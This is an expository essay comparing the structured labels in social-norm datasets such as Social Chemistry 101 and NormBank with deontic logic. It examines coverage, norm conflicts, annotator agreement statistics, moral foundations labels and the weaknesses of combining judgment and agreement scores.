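# Annotation Schemas That Add Structured Labels to Free-Text Social Norms

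## Norms as sentences, as formulas and as labelled records

Social norms are the informal rules of a group. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes norms as marking out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for different members in different situations. A few end up in law, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, but most never do, including those about how close to stand to someone in conversation, how loudly to talk and when to keep the kitchen quiet.

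The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes social norms from habits such as brushing one's teeth every morning, which many people would keep doing whatever they expected of others. It also presents the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people follow a social norm because they believe that others will follow it and that others think one ought to.

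Since about 2020, researchers in natural language processing have collected social norms in bulk, mostly by paying people online to write them down. Several groups also attached fields to each norm. A field is a labelled slot that an annotator fills from a fixed list or with a few words, and a norm with its filled fields makes a record.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 short rules about 104,000 everyday situations and broke them down along twelve dimensions. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of rule to chatbots, with 99,000 rules about what is right or wrong in 38,000 exchanges. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) started instead from a behavior and collected the conditions under which people would find it expected, okay or unexpected, which produced 155,000 norms.

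A labelled record looks like a compromise between plain language and logic. Whether it is a good one depends on what share of real norms and circumstances the format can express (coverage) and how well complex norms can be built from simpler parts (composition).

### One norm in three forms

Forbes and colleagues call their unit of data a rule of thumb, which is a short sentence that judges an action. Their example is "It's rude to run the blender at 5am".

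An ordinary sentence can express fine distinctions and exceptions. English has separate words for "rude", the stronger "wrong" and the quite different "illegal", and a writer can add an exception such as "unless the neighbors are away". This richness attracts Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), who wrote *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*. They want the programs in multi-agent systems (MASs), which act and interact with one another, to handle norms in ordinary language, because the symbolic reasoning of older systems is brittle and each system's norms are tied to one formalism.

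The sentence does not spell out everything that follows from it. A human reader sees at once that 4:50 is no better than 5:00, and that a hand whisk would be fine because the trouble is the noise. Language models draw many such inferences too, but not reliably. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of logical patterns, found that even the best models it covered were often inconsistent on steps as basic as going from "obligatory" to "permitted", and that they had particular trouble with negation. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but reliability would still depend on which model reads the sentence, and another reader may infer something else.

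Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, starts from the other end. Let *e* stand for "it is 5am" and *b* for "someone runs the blender". The norm becomes

O(¬b | e)

which reads: given *e*, it ought to be the case that not *b*. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, compare many ways of reasoning with norms, and a conditional of this shape is nearly all they assume. From O(¬b | e) and the fact *e*, a rule called factual detachment yields O¬b: nobody ought to run the blender now. On the traditional definitions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, an act is impermissible exactly when its negation is obligatory, so *b* is impermissible as well. Anyone who accepts the rules gets the same answer every time.

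However, the formula loses much of the sentence's meaning. It omits "rude," and a rude act that people still have a right to perform doesn't fit comfortably into the traditional categories of obligatory, optional or impermissible. Nothing in the formula connects *b* with noise or sleeping neighbors, and *e* covers 5am but not 4:50 until someone writes another rule.

Now the record. An annotator might fill some of the fields from Social Chemistry 101 like this:

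| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | running the blender at 5am |
| Judgment | it's rude |
| Category | social norms |
| Moral foundation | care/harm |
| Social judgment | bad |
| Anticipated agreement | about 75–90% |
| Legality | legal |
| Cultural pressure | pressure against |

A labelled record can mark the act as both rude and legal. Its fields hold degrees, whereas the formula had only yes or no. A researcher can retrieve every rule about acts that are bad but lawful, or count the rules that concern loyalty. The record also keeps the original sentence.

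In the labelled record, the condition "at 5am", which the formula isolated as *e*, is still plain English inside the text of the action, and no field marks it as a condition. NormBank, by contrast, gives conditions their own slots, such as the time of day or a person's role, and each filled slot is a constraint. The labelled record's values also come without rules of inference, so nothing follows from "bad" together with "pressure against" unless someone supplies a rule.

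This makes coverage slightly hard to assess. A record that keeps its sentence covers everything the sentence does, but its fields may cover much less. Ziems and colleagues report that 94% of the constraints in NormBank fit their taxonomy and that 69% use a value from a ready-made menu. Those figures are high, but they leave out any circumstance that annotators couldn't write as a constraint. Ziems and colleagues also acknowledge that some situations can't reasonably be expressed as a set of constraints.

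### Norms and reports about norms

Another difference is that the formula O(¬b | e) is a norm, while the record reports what an annotator believes others think of blenders at dawn. Forbes and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, which studies the judgments people make, rather than prescriptive ethics, which tries to settle how people ought to act. The later datasets carry similar disclaimers. Ziems and colleagues do not treat the rules in the Moral Integrity Corpus as universally binding, and NormBank users must confirm in a data use agreement that they will not take the dataset for advice.

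"Most people would call this rude" does not logically imply "don't do it". One could hope to predict how people will judge a case that nobody has put to them, but opinions do not combine the way propositions do. If 75% of people accept one rule and 75% accept another, the share who accept both can be anywhere from 50% to 75%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The level of agreement with a combined rule therefore can't be calculated from the agreement fields of the two separate rules.

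### Five things a logic of norms can do

What would it take for records to combine norms as logic does? Five abilities make a workable test.

1. Join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Running the blender is rude at 5am or after midnight, provided that the whole building is not up for a party.
2. Use variables for persons and roles. In "a guest should not run the blender while the host is asleep", the sleeper has to be the host of that very guest. Logic secures this by repeating a letter: for all *x* and *y*, if *x* is *y*'s guest and *y* is asleep, then *x* ought not to run the blender.
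3. Nest one norm inside another, or order events in time. "If you may use the kitchen, you must clean it" puts a permission inside the condition of an obligation. "Apologize after you have woken someone" needs a before and an after.
4. Say which norm wins in a conflict.
5. Derive a verdict for a new case, as factual detachment does above.

The list is demanding for logics too. Parent and van der Torre work with whole propositions and leave variables, nested operators, time and actions to richer languages, for which they know of few benchmark examples. They also consider it an open question whether one method could serve every discipline. "As logic does" therefore has to mean "as some logic does", and it would be unfair to judge a record against an ideal system that nobody has agreed on.

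Collections of norms are full of conflicts. For the situation "wanting to call the cops on my neighbors", Forbes and colleagues point to a norm of reporting crimes and a norm of being friends with one's neighbors. Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system, has an axiom against genuine conflicts, under which not-*p* can't be obligatory if *p* is. Two obligations that directly conflict therefore produce a contradiction.

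Dropping the axiom is not enough, because a single conflict in the data can still make nearly anything obligatory. Suppose that someone ought to run the blender, Ob, and also ought not to, O¬b. Many logics allow one to weaken an obligation, so Ob gives O(b ∨ c), where *c* can be nearly anything, such as painting the fence. Together with O¬b this gives O(¬b ∧ c), which weakens to Oc, so the person ought to paint the fence. Parent and van der Torre discuss this derivation under the name of van Fraassen's paradox.

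A common remedy is to treat norms as defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but further information can cancel them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) illustrates this kind of reasoning with Tweety, who is inferred to fly because Tweety is a bird, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic does not allow such retractions because it is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. In Parent and van der Torre's example from table manners, one ought not to eat with one's fingers unless the dish is asparagus, in which case one ought to. The rule with the more specific condition takes precedence here, but in law the higher-ranking or later rule may take precedence instead.

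Specificity alone will not do, however. Consider two additions to the blender norm:

- If you do run the blender at 5am, wrap it in a towel.
- If a patient in the house needs a liquid breakfast at 5am, run the blender.

Both have narrower conditions than the original norm, and both call for a running blender, which the original rules out. But only the patient creates an exception that cancels the norm. Someone who wraps the blender in a towel has still been rude, just less so, because the towel only limits the damage of the violation. Parent and van der Torre use a similar puzzle about fences and dogs to show that a check for specificity and inconsistency cannot by itself distinguish the two cases.

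A format may let people write down a combination of constraints but offer no way to derive its verdict from the verdicts on the parts. NormBank's annotators could join constraints with AND and OR, as in "the person is a waiter AND the person is working". Yet as Ziems and colleagues observe, it is typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, and okay to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Somebody who knows this has to supply the label. A defeasible logic would do only a little better. It could carry "okay" over to the combined case by default and withdraw it once somebody added a rule about waiters on duty, but it could not produce that rule itself.

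### Measuring the quality of the labels

Because the fields hold human judgments, researchers need some way to tell whether the labels are any good. The obvious one is agreement between annotators. Raw percentages flatter, since people who guess also agree some of the time, so statistics such as Fleiss' kappa correct for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

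A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar and can account for how far apart two ratings on a scale are. The intraclass correlation compares how much ratings vary between items with how much they vary between raters of the same item.

Low agreement between annotators is not always a bad sign. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks annotators for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a written guideline. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The group asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" agreed 74% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.20. The group given detailed guidelines agreed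 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group, given only a short definition of hate speech, had a kappa of 0.15, so the detail of the guidelines seems to have made the difference.

In a descriptive task, a low kappa may reflect real differences of belief or plain carelessness, and kappa alone cannot show which. A single norm record can mix both kinds of task. In Social Chemistry 101, annotators are asked to go by their own feelings when they label cultural pressure, but to transcribe what the rule meant when they label social judgment, whatever they think of it. Disagreement about cultural pressure may therefore be worth keeping as data, while disagreement about what the rule meant points to a mistake or an unclear rule.

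F1 measures how well one set of labels matches another, usually a model's against the annotators'. Suppose a model marks 100 rules as matters of loyalty, the annotators marked 80, and 60 rules appear in both sets. Precision is 60/100 and recall is 60/80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. A model that never uses a rare label can still have high accuracy, but its F1 for that label is zero. Micro-F1 pools the counts over all labels, and it equals accuracy when each norm takes exactly one value.

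For ordered scales, such as how severe a violation is, researchers often report Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. It measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together and is unaffected by any constant difference between them, so a model that rates every violation one step too severe still scores 1. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues also report the mean squared error, which does include this difference.

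## How a rule of thumb is written and divided into parts

One situation in Social Chemistry 101 reads "using his stuff after he told me not to". It comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. A paid worker wrote a rule of thumb for it: "It is wrong to use someone's things without permission". Another worker split the rule into a judgment, "it is wrong", and an action, "using someone's things without permission". The second worker also marked that the narrator should follow the rule and explicitly does what it condemns.

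Workers also add labels for agreement, legality and so on. They attach each label to the whole rule or to the action alone, so the labels cannot cover a circumstance that someone left out while writing or splitting the sentence.

### Where the situations come from

Forbes's 2021 dissertation, *From Physical to Social Commonsense*, lists four sources for the 104,000 situations. About 32,000 are titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 are titles from r/AmITheAsshole. Another 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 are titles from the archives of the advice column Dear Abby.

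About 60% of the situations come from two forums where people share their personal troubles, so many involve girlfriends, roommates and in-laws. Uncontroversial norms are more likely to come from the stories. For example, a worker who read "I decided to throw all my bait into the water" wrote "It's bad to be wasteful". Forbes limits the scope of the data to English-speaking cultures in North America. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) describes the norms of r/AmITheAsshole users as often confrontational and justice-seeking.

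The situations are also very short. They average 11 words in the part of the dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used to train language models, and the researchers had another model expand them into scenarios of about 250 words. The person who posted about the borrowed stuff probably explained who "he" was and what happened, but the worker who wrote the rule saw only the title.

### What the workers had to write

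Workers wrote between one and five rules for each situation, which gave 292,000 rules, or 2.8 per situation. The instructions told them to explain the basics of social norms as one would to a five-year-old. They also set some more specific requirements:

| Requirement | A rule that meets it | A rule that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Take the situation as inspiration | "It is wrong to use someone's things without permission", for the borrowed stuff | "You should not smoke inside", for the borrowed stuff |
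| Judge an action | "It's wrong to ditch your friends" | "Pornography is frowned upon" |
| Make sense without the situation | "It's rude to refuse a meal someone made for you" | "You should try it interactions you have with people you do not care for" |
| Be neither too specific nor too vague | "It is rude to be selfish" | "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" (too specific); "It's bad to do bad things" (too vague) |
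| Express a distinct idea | "People should not steal from others", next to "It is bad to betray a friend" | "It's polite to be unselfish", next to "It is rude to be selfish" |

The pornography rule and the garbled "try it" rule are real entries that workers were supposed to split but rejected instead. Workers could reject any rule they found confusing, vague or poor, and they rejected about 2%. They weren't always consistent. Another worker accepted "Fighting is frowned upon" and recorded the judgment as "it's wrong". Perhaps that rule was easier to accept because fighting is an action, whereas "pornography" could mean making it, watching it or selling it.

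About 260,000 of the 292,000 rules are unique. This is presumably the number of different wordings, and the number of different norms must be lower. For example, "You shouldn't tell your friend who they can't be friends with" and "It's not right to tell another person who to spend time with" are separate rules in the data, though anyone who accepts the second is unlikely to reject the first.

Requiring rules of thumb to be general can help them cover the right cases. In a talk on the dataset, Forbes and colleagues start from the situation "my roommate ran the blender at 5am" and arrive at the rule "it's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping". This rule applies at 4:50 as well as at 5:00, and it doesn't prohibit using a quiet hand whisk.

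But a general rule also has more exceptions. Forbes points out that statements like "it's rude to wake someone up in the middle of the night" nearly always have them, such as when the house is on fire. The rules average ten words, which leaves little room to state exceptions, and the record has no field for them.

### Judgment and action

The worker splits a rule by copying out the judgment and rewriting the action as a gerund, the "-ing" form of the verb. For example, "You should put your pet down if they are suffering" becomes the judgment "You should" and the action "putting your pet down if they are suffering". Because workers separate judgments such as "it's wrong to", "you shouldn't" and "it's expected that you'll" from the action in the same way, researchers can compare actions across rules even when the judgments are worded differently. They can also ask a worker how good or bad the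 action is, or whether it is legal, separately from whether the rule is right.

Some rules are about experiences rather than actions. Forbes gives the example "It is sad to lose a family member". Workers classified about 252,000 of the split rules as being about actions and 33,000 as being about experiences, for which the remaining action fields stay empty. They put feelings in both categories. One worker treated "feeling smothered by a clingy partner" as an experience, while another treated "being depressed" as an action and recorded that it is legal.

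Workers do not always divide a rule into action and judgment the same way. Forbes reports that 400 rules were each broken down 50 times, and another 8,000 were each broken down five times. For one of the 400, "Making dinner is economical as opposed to eating out", many workers recorded "making dinner as opposed to eating out" as the action and "is economical" as the judgment. Some kept only "making dinner" as the action, which loses the comparison. Others chose "it's expected" as the judgment and included the point about economy in the action. One worker recorded "as opposed to eating out" as the judgment. This rule is awkward and closer to a household tip than a norm, and simpler sentences cause less disagreement. The 50 workers who split "You have to do whatever is necessary in an emergency situation" mostly differed over small matters, such as whether to write "have to" or "you should".

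Negation is harder to confine to one field. One worker split "You shouldn't avoid paying off your debt" into the judgment "you shouldn't" and the action "avoiding paying off your debt". Another worker split a rule that following a stranger to flirt should be avoided into the judgment "should" and the action "avoiding following a stranger to flirt". Both actions begin with "avoiding", even though the first is something you shouldn't do and the second is something you should. No field marks an action as negated, so anyone who wants all the rules about following strangers has to notice that the second action is the opposite of the one they are looking for.

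The record sometimes leaves out half of the rule. One worker wrote that putting on too much weight is unhealthy, which is why people should eat properly and exercise. The action in the record is "putting on too much weight", and the advice about food and exercise appears only in the original sentence.

### Conditions inside the action

In the action "being angry when your friend talks to someone you used to date", the judgment applies to the anger, and the friend's conversation with your ex is the condition under which it holds. This condition stays in the action text, like "at 5am" in the blender record, because the worker has slots for the judgment and the action but not for conditions.

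Every label on the action therefore applies to both the anger and what prompted it. If a worker marks the action as acceptable, a reader can't tell from the fields whether anger at a friend is acceptable in general or only because the ex is involved. A researcher who wants to change only the condition, for example to a friend who talks to a rival at work, also has to rewrite the sentence.

Searching for words such as "if", "when" and "while" would recover only some of the conditions afterwards. It would find those in the rules about suffering pets and sleeping neighbors, and the one in "when not liking the name someone picks for their baby, telling them kindly", where the worker turned the rule's "if" into "when". It would miss the condition of place in "You should not smoke inside" and the condition in "minors smoking", which is who the smoker is. A search for "without" would find the missing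 permission in the rule about borrowed things, which is a condition, but also "making plans without your friends", where "without your friends" is arguably part of the action.

A condition can even end up in the judgment. One rule is that an employer should ask an employee before scheduling them on days when they said they couldn't work. The annotator recorded the judgment as "An employer should", so a search through the actions won't show that the rule applies only to employers.

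### Tying a rule to the people in the situation

A rule that makes sense on its own has lost touch with the people who prompted it, and three grounding fields restore the link. First, workers mark every phrase in the situation that refers to a person. In "My brother chased after the Uber driver" they would mark the brother and the driver. Three workers do this for each situation, Forbes and the rest of the team keep the largest set that any of them found, and the narrator is always on the list. The worker who splits the rule then answers three questions:

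- Which of these people should heed the rule?
- Which of them is the likeliest to perform the action?
- Does that person perform it? The choices are explicitly, probably, hypothetically, probably not and explicitly not.

For the first two, the worker can also answer that no listed person fits.

The person who should heed the rule is often not the narrator. The debt rule comes from the situation "calling out my gf for not tackling her debt", and the worker addressed it to the girlfriend, who explicitly avoids paying. The person who should heed the rule can also differ from the person who does the action it describes. For "asking a minor why she carried a juul to school", a worker addressed "It's bad for minors to smoke" to the narrator but named the minor as the one who probably smokes.

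The list includes only people mentioned in the situation, so the employer in the scheduling rule could not appear on it. The narrator was the only person listed, and the worker had to answer that the rule targets no one on the list.

It can be hard to tell from one sentence whether somebody performs the action. The rule about emergencies belongs to the sentence "He needed to break the glass with his fist". Workers could agree that the rule was about him, but some marked the action as explicit, some as probable and some as hypothetical, because the sentence doesn't make clear whether he broke the glass.

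### Punching a friend who stole from me

Forbes's dissertation uses the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" to show how several rules can apply to one event, and it assigns each rule to a person. The last column below shows a plausible way to fill the remaining field.

| Rule | Who should heed it | Action | Does that person do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unacceptable to injure a person | narrator | injuring a person | explicitly |
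| People should not steal from others | friend | stealing from others | explicitly |
| It is bad to betray a friend | friend | betraying a friend | probably |
| It is OK to want to take revenge | narrator | wanting to take revenge | probably |

Whoever wrote the third rule had to see the theft as a betrayal, because the situation doesn't use that word. Letting people add relevant descriptions of an event is a strength of the format, and the grounding fields keep the friend's wrongs separate from the narrator's.

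The narrator gets one rule against the punch and one that seems to excuse it. Do they conflict? Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, offer a way to check. They represent a norm by the agent who holds it, a behavior, a context and a status, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible. In their system a prohibition passes down from a behavior to its more specific forms:

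if q → p, then Imp(p) → Imp(q)

Punching a person injures them, so a rule against injuring people also makes punching them impermissible. "OK" roughly means "optional", or neither obligatory nor impermissible. If a behavior is optional, it follows only that its more specific forms are not obligatory. Even if every such punch involves wanting revenge, the rule that wanting revenge is OK implies only that nobody has to throw the punch. The two rules are compatible, so the narrator may want revenge but must not punch anyone.

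A clearer conflict comes from the situation "asking my boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex", which Forbes and colleagues also use. Two of its rules are addressed to the narrator:

- "It's okay to ask your significant other to stop doing something you're uncomfortable with."
- "It's not right to tell another person who to spend time with."

The request falls under both norms if asking counts as telling. Neither kind of action contains the other, since one can ask a partner to stop smoking, or tell a child whom to play with. Olson and colleagues call this an intersecting conflict. In the formal system of *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), the prohibition takes precedence wherever such norms overlap, regardless of which came first. The narrator therefore should not ask, though many people would take the narrator's side.

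Social Chemistry 101 stores the two rules next to each other, but no field marks them as conflicting or records a verdict on the request itself. The usual tie-breakers don't help much, because a record has no date for the norm and no rank for its author, and it is hard to compare how specific the rules are when their conditions are written in running text.

Workers estimate how many people agree with each rule, but those estimates don't determine which rule should take priority when two conflict. Nearly everyone accepts that it's rude to wake people at night, but you should still wake them if the house is on fire.

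There is a reason to keep both conflicting rules, since a descriptive dataset that resolved every conflict would misrepresent a population that hasn't resolved them. But the dataset could also have recorded how many people think each rule should prevail while remaining descriptive.

### Combining the parts

The format fails one of the five tests of whether norms can be combined as they are in logic, because it has no way to rank conflicting norms. The fields also do badly on the other four tests, while the sentence does less badly.

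The text of a rule can use "and", "or" and "not" freely. For example, "respecting your classmates and helping them out" is treated as a single action, with a single field for whether the person performs it. No value in that field is accurate for someone who respects their classmates but never helps them. The schema also has no operation for turning a rule into its opposite. When Nguyen and colleagues wanted norm-breaking counterparts to the rules, they had a language model write them.

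The schema handles variables slightly better, since marking the narrator as the person who should heed a rule is a bit like replacing *x* with a particular person. But the rule "It is wrong to use someone's things without permission" also involves the owner, who must be the one to give permission. The record lists "his" among the characters of the situation but doesn't link that character to the "someone" in the rule.

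The missing permission is also an example of one norm inside another, since a permission is part of the condition of a prohibition. In "Being unfaithful to your partner and then lying about it", the word "then" matters because it gives the order of events. A reader understands both examples, but the fields record neither the nesting nor the order.

The grounding fields allow one simple inference about a verdict. If a rule condemns an action and a worker has marked that the narrator explicitly performs it, a program can conclude that the narrator has done something wrong by that rule. This resembles factual detachment, except that a person has already done the difficult part by recognizing "using his stuff after he told me not to" as a case of using someone's things without permission. To derive a verdict for a situation that no worker has seen, a person or program would first have to match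 it to a rule in the same way.

Even this simple inference is unsafe when a condition is embedded in the action. Nguyen and colleagues chose the dataset because its rules "serve as executable policies", but a program can execute a policy only if it can tell when the policy applies. The rule about putting down a suffering pet belongs to the situation "not wanting to put my dog down", which doesn't indicate whether the dog is suffering. The worker marked that the narrator probably doesn't put the dog down. Together, "you should" and "probably not" suggest a likely violation, but the rule may not apply, because it holds only if the pet is suffering.

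## Labels for moral foundation, agreement, cultural pressure and legality

After splitting a rule into a judgment and an action, a worker answers mostly multiple-choice questions. Besides the grounding questions about the people in the situation, Forbes and colleagues ask three questions about the whole rule and five about the action alone. The table lists them in slightly shortened form.

| Field | Applies to | Question | Possible answers | Example |
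|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | rule | Which category fits best? | morality/ethics; social norms; advice; "it is what it is" | It's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost: social norms |
| Moral foundation | rule | Which foundations fit best? | care/harm; fairness/cheating; loyalty/betrayal; authority/subversion; sanctity/degradation | It's rude for a cheerleader to boo their own team: loyalty/betrayal |
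| Agreement with the rule | rule | What portion of people probably agree? | under 1%; about 5–25%; about 50%; about 75–90%; over 90% | It's okay to try again when you fail: about 75–90% |
| Agency | action | Do you do or control this, or do you experience it? | agency; experience | Being stuck in an earthquake: experience |
| Social judgment | action | Which answer best matches the rule's own judgment? | very bad; bad; expected/OK; good; very good | Littering: bad |
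| Agreement with the judgment | action | What portion of people probably agree that the action is, say, bad? | same as for the rule | Telling others why you are ending a relationship is expected/OK: about 75–90% |
| Legality | action | How legal is this where you live? | illegal; depends/tolerated; legal | Using a cellphone while driving: depends/tolerated |
| Cultural pressure | action | How much cultural pressure do you, or people you know, feel about this? | strong pressure against; pressure against; discretionary; pressure for; strong pressure for | Choosing to read before bed: discretionary |

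Workers may tick several categories and foundations, or none, but they give one answer to each of the other questions. The agency question is hard when the action is a feeling. Under the instructions, feeling upset when someone calls you a name is an experience, but being mad about it for two days is something you do.

Forbes and colleagues added the category field to separate moral rules and social norms from tips and general knowledge, such as "It is good to eat when you are hungry". The boundaries between the categories are unclear. In the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, one worker labeled "It is wrong to not pay your utility bills" only as advice, but also marked not paying as very bad and under strong cultural pressure against it. Anyone who filtered out advice to isolate the norms would lose that rule.

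### Five moral foundations

The five pairs come from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with others. According to the theory, people everywhere are born with the same few moral intuitions, which evolved in response to recurring social problems. Each culture, in this account, develops these intuitions in its own way. Forbes and colleagues treat care and harm as one label because the social judgment field already records whether the act is good or bad.

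The label set omits a sixth pair, liberty/oppression, which was a later addition to the theory. This matters for rules about controlling other people, which are common because many of the forum's posts are about couples arguing. One worker labelled "It's wrong to tell your partner what to do" as authority/subversion, and another gave the same label to "You should allow your significant other to have friends of the other sex". The instructions describe authority as deference to traditions or legitimate authority, but both rules are objections to someone's authority. A third rule of this kind, against telling your friend who they can't be friends with, got no foundation. A researcher who retrieves every rule labelled authority/subversion will therefore get demands for deference mixed with complaints about control.

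*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 datasets and lists three objections to moral foundations theory from the literature: it centers on European and American morality, its list of foundations is arbitrary, and it mistakes personality traits such as authoritarianism for morality. The paper also traces most of the datasets to three sources, including Social Chemistry 101, and warns that newer datasets inherit the weaknesses of older ones.

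The psychologist Kurt Gray and his coauthors go further and reject the idea of several moral foundations. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), Schein and Gray propose a single template, in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. In *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (2024), Gray and Pratt argue that people in all cultures moralize what they perceive as harmful, but that cultures differ in what they perceive as harmful. The instructions for Social Chemistry illustrate sanctity with "It's disgusting to pee into a public pool full of people", which Gray would presumably explain by perceived harm to the people in the pool.

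The newest evidence on this side is *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026). Across twelve studies, people's views about who is especially vulnerable to harm and mistreatment explained the link between political ideology and moral judgment, usually better than moral foundations did.

Supporters of Moral Foundations Theory have replied at length. On the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's blog, they asked whether reducing all of morality to harm was too good to be true. They also point to experiments in which people treat violations of sanctity differently from harmful acts, which is hard to explain if both are fundamentally the same. Some of them have also studied the theory outside the West. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* quotes one of these researchers, Mohammad Atari, as concluding that the moral values people endorse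 vary from culture to culture. That partly answers the charge of Western bias, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Gray, who also expects values to vary.

The dispute matters less for a labelling scheme than for psychology, because the five pairs could be useful for sorting rules even if they aren't separate parts of the mind. But if Gray is right, care/harm fits nearly every moral rule, and a label for the victim would be more informative. Social Chemistry has workers mark who should heed the rule and who is most likely to perform the action, but it has no field for who gets hurt.

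Forbes and colleagues tested the labels on politics. They had a model trained on the dataset write rules and labels for 50,000 news headlines, then compared the labels with each outlet's political leaning. Fairness and care correlated with the left, and loyalty and sanctity with the right, as earlier research on the foundations had found. They consider this strong support, but the largest correlation was only 0.05, and authority, the fifth foundation, showed no significant correlation.

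### Whose judgment, and whose agreement

Workers are supposed to mark an action as bad if the rule calls it rude, even if they find it harmless. Forbes and colleagues wanted to keep controversial opinions in the labelled data and mark them as controversial. For example, one rule allows people to hit a car if it is their own and they feel like it. The worker marked hitting the car as expected/OK, as the rule implies, but guessed that only about 5–25% of people would agree.

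Workers are also meant to use the agreement fields to register their own disagreement, but the question is what portion of people agree. A worker who rejects a rule that everyone else seems to accept has to answer "over 90%", so the worker's dissent isn't recorded.

Guesses about what other people think can also be wrong. In one study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of their peers would be. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that people also tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, so a worker's estimate probably reflects some of their own view. It still makes sense to collect these guesses in a dataset of social norms, since on Bicchieri's account people comply with a norm partly because of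 what they believe others think, whether or not they are right.

The answer scale also has gaps. Forbes and colleagues grouped the percentages into five ranges to make the task easier, so a worker who thinks 35% or 60% of people agree has to round to the nearest range.

Workers answer two questions about agreement because the answers can differ. For the rule "People should let others know why they are ending relationships", the worker guessed that half of people would accept the rule, but that 75–90% would call giving a reason "expected/OK". The gap is reasonable, because it is easier to agree that something is OK than that people should do it.

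It also shows a serious weakness in the social judgment scale, whose middle value covers both what is expected and what is merely allowed. Workers gave that value to reporting someone who is abusing kids, where the rule is that you should, and to going on vacation alone, where the rule is that it's fine. Deontic logic has separate operators for obligation and permission, but this field gives both the same value.

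Could the other fields restore the difference? Sometimes they can. The worker who labelled the rule about child abuse marked strong pressure for reporting it, while the solo vacation got pressure against. But take these two rules:

- "It is okay to be concerned about a grandparent's health."
- "It's expected that you'll buy Christmas presents for the kids in your life."

The first norm permits an action and the second expects one, but both actions have the same labels for judgment (expected/OK), agreement (over 90%), legality (legal) and cultural pressure (pressure for). A program therefore has to use the wording, "it is okay" or "expected", to determine whether a norm is an obligation. NormBank has separate labels for "expected" and "okay".

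Some labels are mistakes. The instructions list rude behavior under "bad", but the worker who labelled "Ghosting people is rude" chose "expected/OK" for ghosting and then answered that over 90% of people agree. The worker probably meant that people agree ghosting is rude, but the agreement question repeats the judgment the worker has just picked, so the record implies that nearly everyone finds ghosting acceptable.

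### Multiplying judgment by agreement

To plot the data, Forbes and colleagues turn the labels into numbers. Social judgment runs from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), and agreement from 0 (under 1%) to 4 (over 90%). They then multiply the two:

score = judgment × agreement

The score runs from −8, for acts that everyone agrees are very bad, to 8, for acts that everyone agrees are very good. Between these extremes, very different norms can have the same score.

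| Rule | Judgment | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You shouldn't discriminate against people with disabilities | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| It's impolite to completely ignore your friend without providing a reason | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| Any rule that calls an act very bad and that half of people accept | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| You should report someone that is abusing kids | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| It's fine to go on vacation alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
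| Murdering people is great | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rules tie because five levels of judgment were too few for the workers who labelled them to separate discrimination from bad manners. The third rule ties with them because the score multiplies severity by popularity. A mild wrong that everyone recognizes can therefore get the same score as a grave one that divides the population, although the two are different kinds of norm.

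The problem is worse for a score of 0, which nine of the 25 combinations of judgment and agreement produce. The instructions give "Murdering people is great" as an example of a belief that almost no one holds. If a worker recorded "great" as very good, the score would put murder in the middle of the plot, next to vacations. The fact that almost nobody approves of murder is good evidence that people condemn it, but multiplying by zero discards that evidence.

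The arithmetic also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Both scales are ordinal, so their values have an order but no fixed distance between them. Coding agreement from 1 to 5 would preserve the order equally well, but it would turn the tie at −4 into −5 for the mild wrong and −6 for the grave one. Forbes and colleagues call it "an abuse of notation" even to plot ordinal values as numbers, let alone multiply them, and they offer the plots as illustrations that support no quantitative claims.

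In the plot of moral judgment against cultural pressure, most actions lie along a rough diagonal from bad acts that people feel pressure to avoid, including the illegal ones, to good acts that people feel pressure to do. But some good or bad acts carry no pressure, and some morally neutral acts carry a lot. When Forbes and colleagues plot judgment against agreement, pressure follows judgment closely where nearly everyone agrees, and less closely for controversial views.

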